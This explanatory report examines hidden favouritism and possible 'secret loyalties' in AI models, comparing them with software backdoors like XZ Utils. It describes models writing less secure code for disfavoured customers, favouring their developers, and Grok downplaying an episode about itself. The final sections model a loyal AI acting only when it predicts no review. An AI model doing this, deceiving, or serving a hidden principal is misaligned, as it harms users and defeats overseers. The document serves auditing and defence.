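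In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and told them to name one candidate in each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI replied that the test had used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, did not respond in time.

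Grok's choices may have come largely from its searches. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in its search results for 39 percent of answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. The researchers also found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of Grok's requests. The study shows a strong lean in each model, but not whether it comes from the weights, the search tool or the instructions.

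### Worse code for some customers

Two firms that sell security services have reported a bias in computer code, where users are much less likely to notice it than in an opinion they asked for.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the computer security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1 and was published ten months after the model's release. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added an irrelevant phrase about the customer to the model's instructions, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran 121 variants of each task five times, so each model received 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts. An AI judge rated the code, and it was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code when checked against a human's ratings of 85 answers.

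R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when no phrase was added to the prompt. Lawfare reports a rate of 16 percent for a Western open model. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent, a relative increase of 43 percent.

CrowdStrike tried each variant 250 times, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance could produce one or two gaps of this size among 121 variants. The overall pattern is more convincing than this figure, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, all led to significantly less secure code.

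R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

Booz Allen Hamilton is a large American defence contractor that also offers to evaluate foreign AI models. In May 2026 it tested four Chinese models and one American one. Its report, *What's in America's Code?*, published late that month, compares the flaws in the code each model wrote when it had no information about the customer with the flaws when the customer was a US federal agency.

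| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% |

Kimi, which showed no change, also performed best overall. The increase for Qwen is large, but the table is based on less evidence than the headline figure of more than 2,800 trials suggests. Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs in its technical appendix but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many tasks. That is about 200 per model, and the study used 27 descriptions of the customer. DeepSeek's 5 percent increase could easily be noise, yet Booz Allen's press release lists it among three models that produced "significantly more vulnerable code".

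The comparison also changes two things at once, because a federal agency is both American and a government body. A model that wrote worse code for any government would produce the same result. The 27 descriptions included a Chinese government agency, which would make a better comparison. For refusals, Booz Allen used a close match, asking for the same tool aimed at China and then at Russia. It reports that every Chinese model refused the version aimed at China "in all cases" and accepted the one aimed at Russia. But its chart of refusals on China-related tasks shows no model above 80 percent.

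Outside experts disagreed about the study. In Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London objected that real government staff would not announce their employer in this way, and found too little published evidence for claims about cause or about Chinese models as a class. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, thought the study credible but the difference probably small in practice. He added that users need not name their employer in a prompt, because a coding agent reads the files it works on, and a licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News.

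CrowdStrike's results support Booz Allen's only loosely, because they concern a different DeepSeek model and mostly different customers. Both firms sell protection against the kind of danger they describe, and Booz Allen recommends that the government ban the models it tested. Even so, Booz Allen states that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code.

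### How a model can come to favour someone by accident

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code is a side effect of censorship. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so developers have to train their models to avoid or condemn certain subjects. A model might learn from this to associate the word "Uyghurs" with bad things, and then behave badly when the word appears in an unrelated task. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Heim also found it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers on purpose.

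Training data could also bias a model without any censorship. A model trained mostly on Chinese websites will reproduce some of their assumptions. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) gives an American counterpart, in which a company trains its model on employees' internal writing, which may well be unusually favourable to the company.

Finke and Casper also measured how common favouritism towards a developer is. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 ways of asking, and AI judges scored how favourable each answer was. A raw comparison would be unfair, because some models are more generous than others and some scandals are worse than others. They therefore fitted the equation

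score = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + error

Here μ is the overall average, α adjusts for how favourable the model is in general, β for the story, γ for the judge and ν for the wording of the question. The term χ is ½ when a model discusses its own developer and −½ when it discusses another company, so θ is how much more favourably the model discusses its developer than other companies. A θ of 1 would mean complete praise for the developer and complete condemnation of every other company.

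| Developer | θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Finke and Casper registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose a method to suit the results. In one example, picked because it was extreme, they showed Grok 4.3 an article about the July 2025 episode in which Grok consulted Musk's posts, and asked how a user should respond. Its response described the episode as "a transient reasoning quirk" and advised no change.

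At all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model showed the least favouritism. Developers may be reducing it, or newer models may be better at recognising tests. The effect also depends on the question. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035, and only the company named in the question varied. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 percent higher when the question named Anthropic, GPT-5.5 showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a lower estimate for Google.

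*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) provides the best evidence that such a bias can arise without anyone planning it. In the experiment, models had to put one of two names beside each word in a list of good and bad words. Through OpenAI's developer interface, GPT-4o showed no preference between "GPT" and "Gemini", apparently because it had no information there about which model it was. After a one-line instruction that it was ChatGPT, it matched good words to GPT and bad ones to Gemini 94 percent of the time. When the instruction falsely said that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2 percent.

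The preference extended to the companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98 percent of its choices when it had its real name and in 10 percent when it had a rival's. When Lehr and colleagues told models that they were "Kingo", made by "Ramp AI", the models strongly preferred Ramp AI. The researchers had made up both names, so nobody could have implanted a loyalty to the company. A model's belief about who made it can therefore be enough to produce favouritism.

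This bias also affected practical advice. Lehr and colleagues posed as a hospital and asked how safe a medical chatbot would be. When GPT-4o identified as ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-based chatbot at 4.77 out of 7 and a Gemini-based one at 4.61. When it identified as Gemini, it rated the GPT-based chatbot at 4.57 and the Gemini-based one at 5.12. In half of these advice tests, the researchers told the model to be neutral and unbiased, but this barely reduced the effect.

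Replacing a constant in a firewall, as an intruder did at Juniper, is a deliberate act, and so is installing a tool that inserts a backdoor during a software build. Investigators who find such a change know that someone is responsible, even if they still have to identify that person. Favouritism in a model, however, may arise without anyone intending it.

### Cover for a deliberate loyalty

The more common innocent favouritism is, the weaker a biased answer is as evidence of a deliberate implant. Finke and Casper found favouritism in models from four of seven companies. Suppose all four cases are innocent and a deliberately loyal model would certainly show the same bias. Finding the bias would then multiply the odds of a deliberate implant by 1 ÷ (4/7) = 1.75. An investigator who had put the chance at 5 percent should raise it to only about 8 percent.

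Someone who wanted a loyal model could disguise their intent by keeping the bias no stronger than that of rival companies' models, or by producing it with a method that looks innocent. If a company's internal writing can accidentally bias a model, an executive can add the same writing on purpose, and the training data will look identical. Investigators would have to find evidence of intent in the executive's messages or an employee's testimony.

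Deliberate favouritism is easiest to mistake for an accidental bias when it benefits the developer or its chief executive, because the model's knowledge of its own origins could explain it. Banerjee's list of high-priority principals includes the leaders of AI companies. Favouritism towards the arms manufacturer in the ministry example would be harder to explain this way, because the manufacturer didn't build the drafting model, but fame might explain it instead. GPT-4o rated Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, above OpenAI's Sam Altman even when it identified as ChatGPT, and Lehr and colleagues suggest that this was because Pichai was better known. A manufacturer that appears often and favourably in the training text could gain a similar advantage.

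One way auditors can investigate why a model favours its developer is to tell it that another company built it. If the favouritism stops, the bias probably came from the model's beliefs about itself. If the model still favours the same company whatever identity it is given, something in its training is a better explanation, though the bias could still be accidental. A careful attacker could defeat the test by making the loyalty depend on the model's real identity, and a recent model may not believe the false identity.

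A developer's correction is also hard to interpret. xAI corrected Grok 4 with a new instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs, but an instruction doesn't change the weights. If a model had a real loyalty, the same correction might stop the revealing searches but leave the loyalty in place. Finke and Casper ask the companies to study and report how they shape their models' attitudes towards themselves. So far the public mostly has explanations like xAI's, which is plausible but which only xAI can check.

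### Finding a bias from outside

These discoveries reveal little about intent, but they show a new way to expose favouritism. Willison needed only a $22.50 subscription, Convovo used the ordinary developer interfaces, and CrowdStrike compared answers without having to interpret the model's weights. Anyone who can send a model pairs of prompts that differ in one detail can look for bias this way, whereas Crypto AG's customers could not learn much by typing messages into their machines.

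Matched prompts do not even require a correct answer to compare with. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to eight systems. An AI judge scored each answer for signs such as evasiveness, and for every question i they calculated

dᵢ = the suspect model's score − the median score of the other models

A model whose typical dᵢ is well above zero on one subject but not on others is probably following a policy that its rivals don't share. DeepSeek's own online version of R1 stood out on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects but not on 100 about American politics. Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta.

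Amazon's hosted copy of R1 did not stand out on the Chinese questions. The open version of Llama 4, the model behind Meta's chatbot, did not stand out on questions about Meta either. Some of the bias therefore came from the service rather than the published weights, so an auditor who clears one version of a model can't assume the others are unbiased. The method also depends on the comparison models and would miss a bias that most of them shared.

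When users can see a model's reasoning, it can show a cause behind the statistics. Three of the five developers in Booz Allen's study returned their models' reasoning along with the answers. In one case, MiniMax's model quoted a rule against helping with military work, debated whether to refuse, and then wrote the program with references to six software components that did not exist. A user who saw only the code would not have known that the model had considered refusing.

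Subtle biases take far more answers to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19 to 27.2 percent, at the usual significance level, an auditor needs about 410 answers to each version of the prompt. Detecting a rise from 19 to 20 percent takes about 24,600. Detecting a loyalty that shows only once in many thousands of conversations would take even more.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum say their method is for confirming a suspicion about a particular subject, not for discovering every bias a model might have. People already expected Grok to favour Musk and Chinese models to handle Tibet awkwardly, but few would think to test whether a drafting model favours one arms manufacturer.

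Outsiders also can't send prompts to a private deployment. A ministry may run its own copy of a model, with its own instructions and further training, on a network closed to journalists and researchers. If the loyalty appears only when the model reads the ministry's procurement files, tests of the public version won't detect it. The ministry's staff could run matched prompts, such as by swapping the names and specifications of two manufacturers in the same set of files, but they would first have to suspect their own system.

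## XZ Utils and large samples of hidden flaws: how long concealment lasts

The ministry's staff would have to suspect their own drafting model before they tested it, whereas Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found a backdoor in March 2024 without suspecting one. According to TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor*, he was running small speed tests when he noticed a delay of about half a second in SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely. Login attempts that should have failed at once were using a surprising amount of processor time. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system.

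### A plot of 29 months and an implant of 33 days

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how the backdoor got into XZ Utils. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement, and more followed. Lasse Collin maintained XZ as an unpaid hobby and had told its mailing list about his long-term mental health problems. In the spring of 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and urged him to hand the project over. Many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, so somebody had probably invented these people to put pressure on him. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

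The attack began in February 2024. Jia Tan hid the backdoor in compressed data files that the project used for testing, which reviewers had little reason to examine. The altered script that installed it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so a programmer who read only the repository would have missed it. Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February. On affected machines, the backdoor checked for hidden commands at the start of a login and let the attacker run any program. It therefore needed an outside operator, like the backdoor in SolarWinds' software. Freund reported it privately on 28 March and publicly the next day. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but not their stable releases.

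The plot was 29 months old by then, but the implant was only 33 days old. People who cite XZ as a backdoor that stayed hidden for years confuse the two. For most of that time there was no backdoor to find, and an inspector who declared XZ clean in 2022 would have been right. Similarly, if an engineer spent two years earning access to an AI company's training data, the company's models would have no implanted loyalty during that time, and the company could catch the engineer only by vetting people and watching what they did.

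In March 2023 Jia Tan also changed the settings of a free Google service that searches open-source programs for bugs, to receive its reports on XZ. On 4 March 2024 a memory-checking tool began reporting errors at the backdoor's entry point. Four days later Jia Tan published a false fix, then quietly replaced the backdoor files with a version that removed the errors. An insider who implanted a loyalty at an AI company could do much the same if they also handled complaints about odd answers. Somebody outside the training team should therefore receive those complaints.

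### Discovery through side effects

Freund found the backdoor because it slowed something down. Another accident exposed an attack on LiteLLM, a library that programmers use to connect their software to language models. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded a version that stole passwords and keys. FutureSearch, a company that had unknowingly installed it, explains that the malicious code ran whenever the programming language Python started. The code itself also started Python, and the resulting loop, which the attacker had not intended, crashed the machine.

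According to a timeline published by FutureSearch, the upload occurred at 10:52 and a laptop was forcibly restarted 17 minutes later, at 11:09, after about 11,000 copies of the process had frozen it. An employee asked the AI coding tool Claude Code to investigate the freeze, then used it in the same conversation to analyse the malware and prepare a public warning.

Stuxnet also came to light because computers crashed. Side effects like this would rarely expose a loyalty in a model's weights, because a language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word whatever it has learned. Freund's speed test would have found nothing in such a model. A loyal model might write longer reasoning before it answered, but so might an honest model with a difficult task.

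However, training can have side effects on behaviour. One of Lamerton and Roger's models, for example, also served the wrong politicians. A user who had never heard of secret loyalties could notice and report such behaviour, so a careful attacker would test for such mistakes before release.

### What the large samples measure

XZ and LiteLLM show how discovery can happen, but estimating how long it usually takes requires many cases. The best-known sample comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. These exploits are programs that take advantage of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws with no public fix. The group was still keeping many of the exploits secret, which made the data unusually valuable.

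Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average from when the group found the flaw to when somebody else publicly disclosed it. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. They also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year.

The 5.7 percent and the 6.9 years measure different things, so one can't be substituted for the other in a calculation. The 5.7 percent is a median across separate one-year periods, which varied widely, and the 6.9 years is an average from following 127 individual exploits. The two results look inconsistent because, if exploits lasted 6.9 years on average and the risk of discovery was constant, 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13 percent, would become public in their first year.

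People in the trade disagreed with the longer estimate. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that had supplied an exploit to a law enforcement customer, put the average nearer one year and the maximum at three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the sample is small and possibly unusual. It also says that the study measures when flaws become public, while critics of government stockpiles worry more about rival spy agencies that find the same flaws and keep them secret. Concealment from the public can last much longer than concealment from a rival, as it did with Crypto AG's machines.

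The RAND study counts time from when the group finds a flaw, which may have been in the software for years already. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) counts from when a flawed version first appears on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Most of the flaws in both studies were accidents, so nobody had disguised them.

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) examined 174 malicious packages from three public repositories. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 cases in which attackers used stolen login details to publish malicious versions of existing packages.

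| Sample | Kind of flaw | What the clock measures | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Mostly accidental | A private group's discovery to public disclosure | 5.1 years |
| *Original Sin of npm* | Mostly accidental | First flawed version to public disclosure | 5.9 years |
| *Backstabber's Knife Collection* | Planted, 2015–2019 | Upload to public report | 67 days |
| Santos-Grueiro | Planted in existing packages, 2018–2026 | Upload to removal | 3.1 hours |

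People find planted code much sooner than accidental flaws, probably because planted code usually does something unusual. In the older sample, 56 percent of the malicious packages became active during installation, and most were built to steal data. An accidental flaw causes nothing unusual until somebody exploits it, so people can use the program for years without noticing the flaw.

The two samples contain different kinds of attack, so the fall from 67 days to about three hours may not reflect rapid progress. In the older sample, 61 percent of the packages had names that imitated popular packages, in the hope that a programmer would mistype. Few people install such packages. The attackers in Santos-Grueiro's sample had taken over packages that people already used, including some very popular ones, so many more people could have noticed.

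Some cases lasted much longer than the medians. The older sample's average was 209 days, three times its median, and one package lasted 1,216 days. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole login details for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, from March 2021 to November 2024.

A secret loyalty is like a malicious package in that somebody plants it and it acts for that person's benefit. But the ministry's biased tender would look like ordinary work, so the loyalty might go unnoticed for as long as an accidental flaw. Neither group of studies gives a usable estimate of how long a loyalty would stay hidden in a model.

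Among the packages, the closest match to a narrow secret loyalty may be flatmap-stream, a JavaScript package whose malicious part was encrypted. The decryption key was the short description of one program, so the code could be decrypted only inside that program. It also checked how much money was in a cryptocurrency wallet. Of the 174 packages, 41 percent checked some condition before acting, and testers who did not know the condition might see nothing. Testers would have the same trouble with a narrow secret loyalty, except that an analyst can see that a package contains an encrypted block.

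### How fast scanners work now

Automated scanners have made it possible to check packages on a large scale with little effort. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 packages from PyPI. The scanner found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms a day, few enough for one person to check. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports a detector that takes about 34 seconds per package and found 219 malicious ones that PyPI then removed. At the earlier trial's pace of about 2,500 packages a day, one copy of this detector would have to run nearly 24 hours a day to keep up.

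Removal is also fast once someone reports a package. PyPI (2025) processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66 percent within four hours and 92 percent within a day. These times start with the report, so a package that went unnoticed for three years and was removed an hour after being reported would count as one hour.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report of the malicious LiteLLM versions came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. People and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times by then.

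PyPI recommends that programmers wait a few days before installing a new version of a package. Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict wait of one day would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the sample. A ministry could similarly wait some months before adopting a new AI model, while other users discovered any problems. This would help against a loyalty that showed in many people's conversations. But if the loyalty activated only when the model drafted this ministry's tenders, other users would not discover it, however long the ministry waited.

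Scanners can check packages for malicious code quickly because most malicious packages contain recognisable instructions to collect passwords or contact a strange server. Nobody knows of an equally recognisable sign of implanted loyalty in a model's weights.

### The cases nobody has found

Most of these figures cover only flaws that somebody eventually found, because the time from release to disclosure can't be measured for a flaw that nobody has disclosed. The resulting averages understate how long flaws stay hidden, possibly by a wide margin.

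Suppose investigators know of four implants, which they found after 2, 5, 8 and 20 years. The average is 35 / 4 = 8.75 years. Now suppose six more implants have each stayed hidden for 15 years so far. Leaving them out would be wrong, and so would treating them as if somebody had found them after 15 years. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, the right method is to add up all the years of concealment and divide by the number of discoveries:

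(2 + 5 + 8 + 20 + 6 × 15) / 4 = 125 / 4 ≈ 31 years.

The average is now more than three times as long, although the four known cases are the same. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only four discoveries, and a 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 14 to 115 years. It also depends heavily on the number of hidden cases. With 20 hidden cases instead of six, the average would be (35 + 300) / 4, or about 84 years.

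Ablon and Bogart could make this correction because the private group told them about exploits that were still secret. They also checked whether a constant rate of discovery fit their data. With an average of 6.9 years, a constant rate implies a median of about 4.8 years, close to the 5.07 years estimated without that assumption. But even this sample was incomplete, because the group had held back an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits due to current operations.

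With implants, usually only the people who planted them know how many are still hidden, and they have no reason to publish a list. Banerjee makes this point about states that sabotage each other's technology. The public knows about Stuxnet and about Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, but the most successful operations stay secret. Victims often prefer to keep quiet too. The figures on how long American spies lasted likewise leave out spies who were never discovered.

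A constant rate is also a guess. The easiest implants might be found early, leaving much harder ones, and 31 years would then be too short. Or a new method might expose many old implants at once, as the study of later Stuxnet versions exposed an earlier one that had been in a malware archive since 2007.

### Endings other than discovery

An implant can also stop working, or its owner can give it up, before anyone finds it. Crypto AG's owners liquidated the company in 2018, two years before the public learned that the CIA had secretly owned it. The FBI secretly ran ANOM, a supplier of encrypted phones to criminals, and closed it in June 2021 to make arrests. Nobody knows how long ANOM would have stayed secret if the FBI had kept running it.

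These cases belong in the total years of concealment but not in the number of discoveries. If the owner of another implant withdrew it undetected after 10 years, the estimate above would become 135 / 4, or about 34 years. This calculation is reasonable only if the withdrawal had nothing to do with the danger of discovery. The group in the RAND study disclosed eight of its own flaws, in some cases because it thought someone else was about to find them. Counting such a flaw as if it could have stayed hidden as long as any other would make concealment look easier than it is.

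Ordinary maintenance can also disable an implant. Of the 207 exploits, 21 relied on flaws that programmers had removed from current versions without recognising them as security problems. Several exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working this way. The XZ backdoor nearly did too. On 29 February 2024, five days after the backdoored release, a programmer proposed a change to another piece of Linux software that would have cut the connection between XZ and the login program. The project accepted the change on 5 March. If the distributions had adopted it sooner, the backdoor would have stopped working and perhaps nobody would have noticed it.

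Developers replace AI models within months, so a model with an implanted loyalty may normally be withdrawn before anyone discovers the loyalty. A historian who later learned of a loyalty in a model withdrawn after eight months could say only that it had stayed hidden for at least eight months. If the model had passed the loyalty to its successor, the historian would also have to count the time it stayed hidden there.

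### Counting conversations instead of years

Years may also be the wrong unit, because what exposes a product is often use. The package that stole Amazon login details lasted three years and eight months, and LiteLLM's malicious code lasted two and a half hours. But the first had only 37,100 downloads in all that time. If LiteLLM's downloads came at an even pace, it had about 62,000 before anyone reported it. Measured in downloads, the package that seemed so well hidden had the shorter life. (Downloads are a rough measure, since machines make many of them and nobody is watching.)

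A model's conversations can be counted in the same way. Suppose each conversation has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of exposing the loyalty. The chance that a billion conversations expose it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 percent,

where e is about 2.718. A popular assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would reach a billion in ten days. A ministry's private copy that had 1,000 a day would need more than 2,700 years. The loyalty and the risk per conversation are the same in both, so a concealment time in years would mainly reflect how many people used the model.

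This encouraging result for users of popular models assumes that the risk of detection is the same in every conversation, whatever the model decides. That assumption fails if the model acts only where it predicts nobody will notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a billion conversations include 100,000 opportunities to help the principal. Somebody reviews the work carefully in 10,000 of them, with a 1 in 100 chance of recognising a disloyal act. Nobody reviews the work in the other 90,000, where the chance is 1 in 10 million.

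| What the model does | Disloyal acts | Expected exposures | Chance of at least one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at every opportunity | 100,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |
| Acts only when nobody will review the work | 90,000 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| Tries to do so, but misjudges 1 in 100 of the reviewed cases | 90,100 | 1.009 | 64% |

Giving up a tenth of its opportunities reduces the model's expected exposures by a factor of about 11,000. A billion conversations without a complaint would then be very weak evidence of honesty. But a small error rate removes most of this advantage. If the model misclassifies 100 of the 10,000 reviewed cases as unobserved, it will probably get caught.

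Auditors would therefore have to measure how accurately the model can predict whether anyone will check its work, and how likely people are to recognise a disloyal act in the situations the model considers safe. The average likelihood across all situations is a poor guide to the likelihood in those. Auditors have no released model with a confirmed secret loyalty to study, so the first estimates would have to come from laboratory models. Researchers could give reviewers a stream of work from a model with an implanted loyalty, without telling them about the loyalty, and count the disloyal acts before somebody noticed.

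Defenders can make the second number larger by reviewing work at random, if the model can't predict which pieces they will pick. Suppose the ministry secretly reviews one in every 1,000 documents that seem to go out unchecked, and reviewers recognise a biased document one time in ten. Each biased document then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the model. If the model writes 90,000 of them, the ministry can expect to catch nine. If it writes only 100, it has about a 99 percent chance of escaping notice.

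The number of acts before discovery is therefore a more useful measure than years or conversations. In this example the average is 10,000. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much the attacker gains from each act. A manufacturer might need hundreds of biased tenders to make the scheme worthwhile, while someone planning a coup might need the model to act only once.

Defenders can also try to set off the hidden behaviour themselves instead of waiting for users to create the right situation. Banerjee suggests running all of a model's training data through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. If poisoned examples taught the model a trigger, the trigger should be somewhere in that data, so the test would set it off. This would take a lot of computing power, and the developer would need proof that nobody had removed the poisoned examples from its stored copy. The test might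 work against a narrow secret loyalty, whose activating condition should also appear in the training examples. But a model that decided case by case whether to act on its loyalty could recognise the test and do nothing.

If the provider keeps its records, a model's implanted loyalty stays hidden only if it also escapes detection by future readers with better tools. Deleting the records after a month limits their examination to the people and tools available that month.
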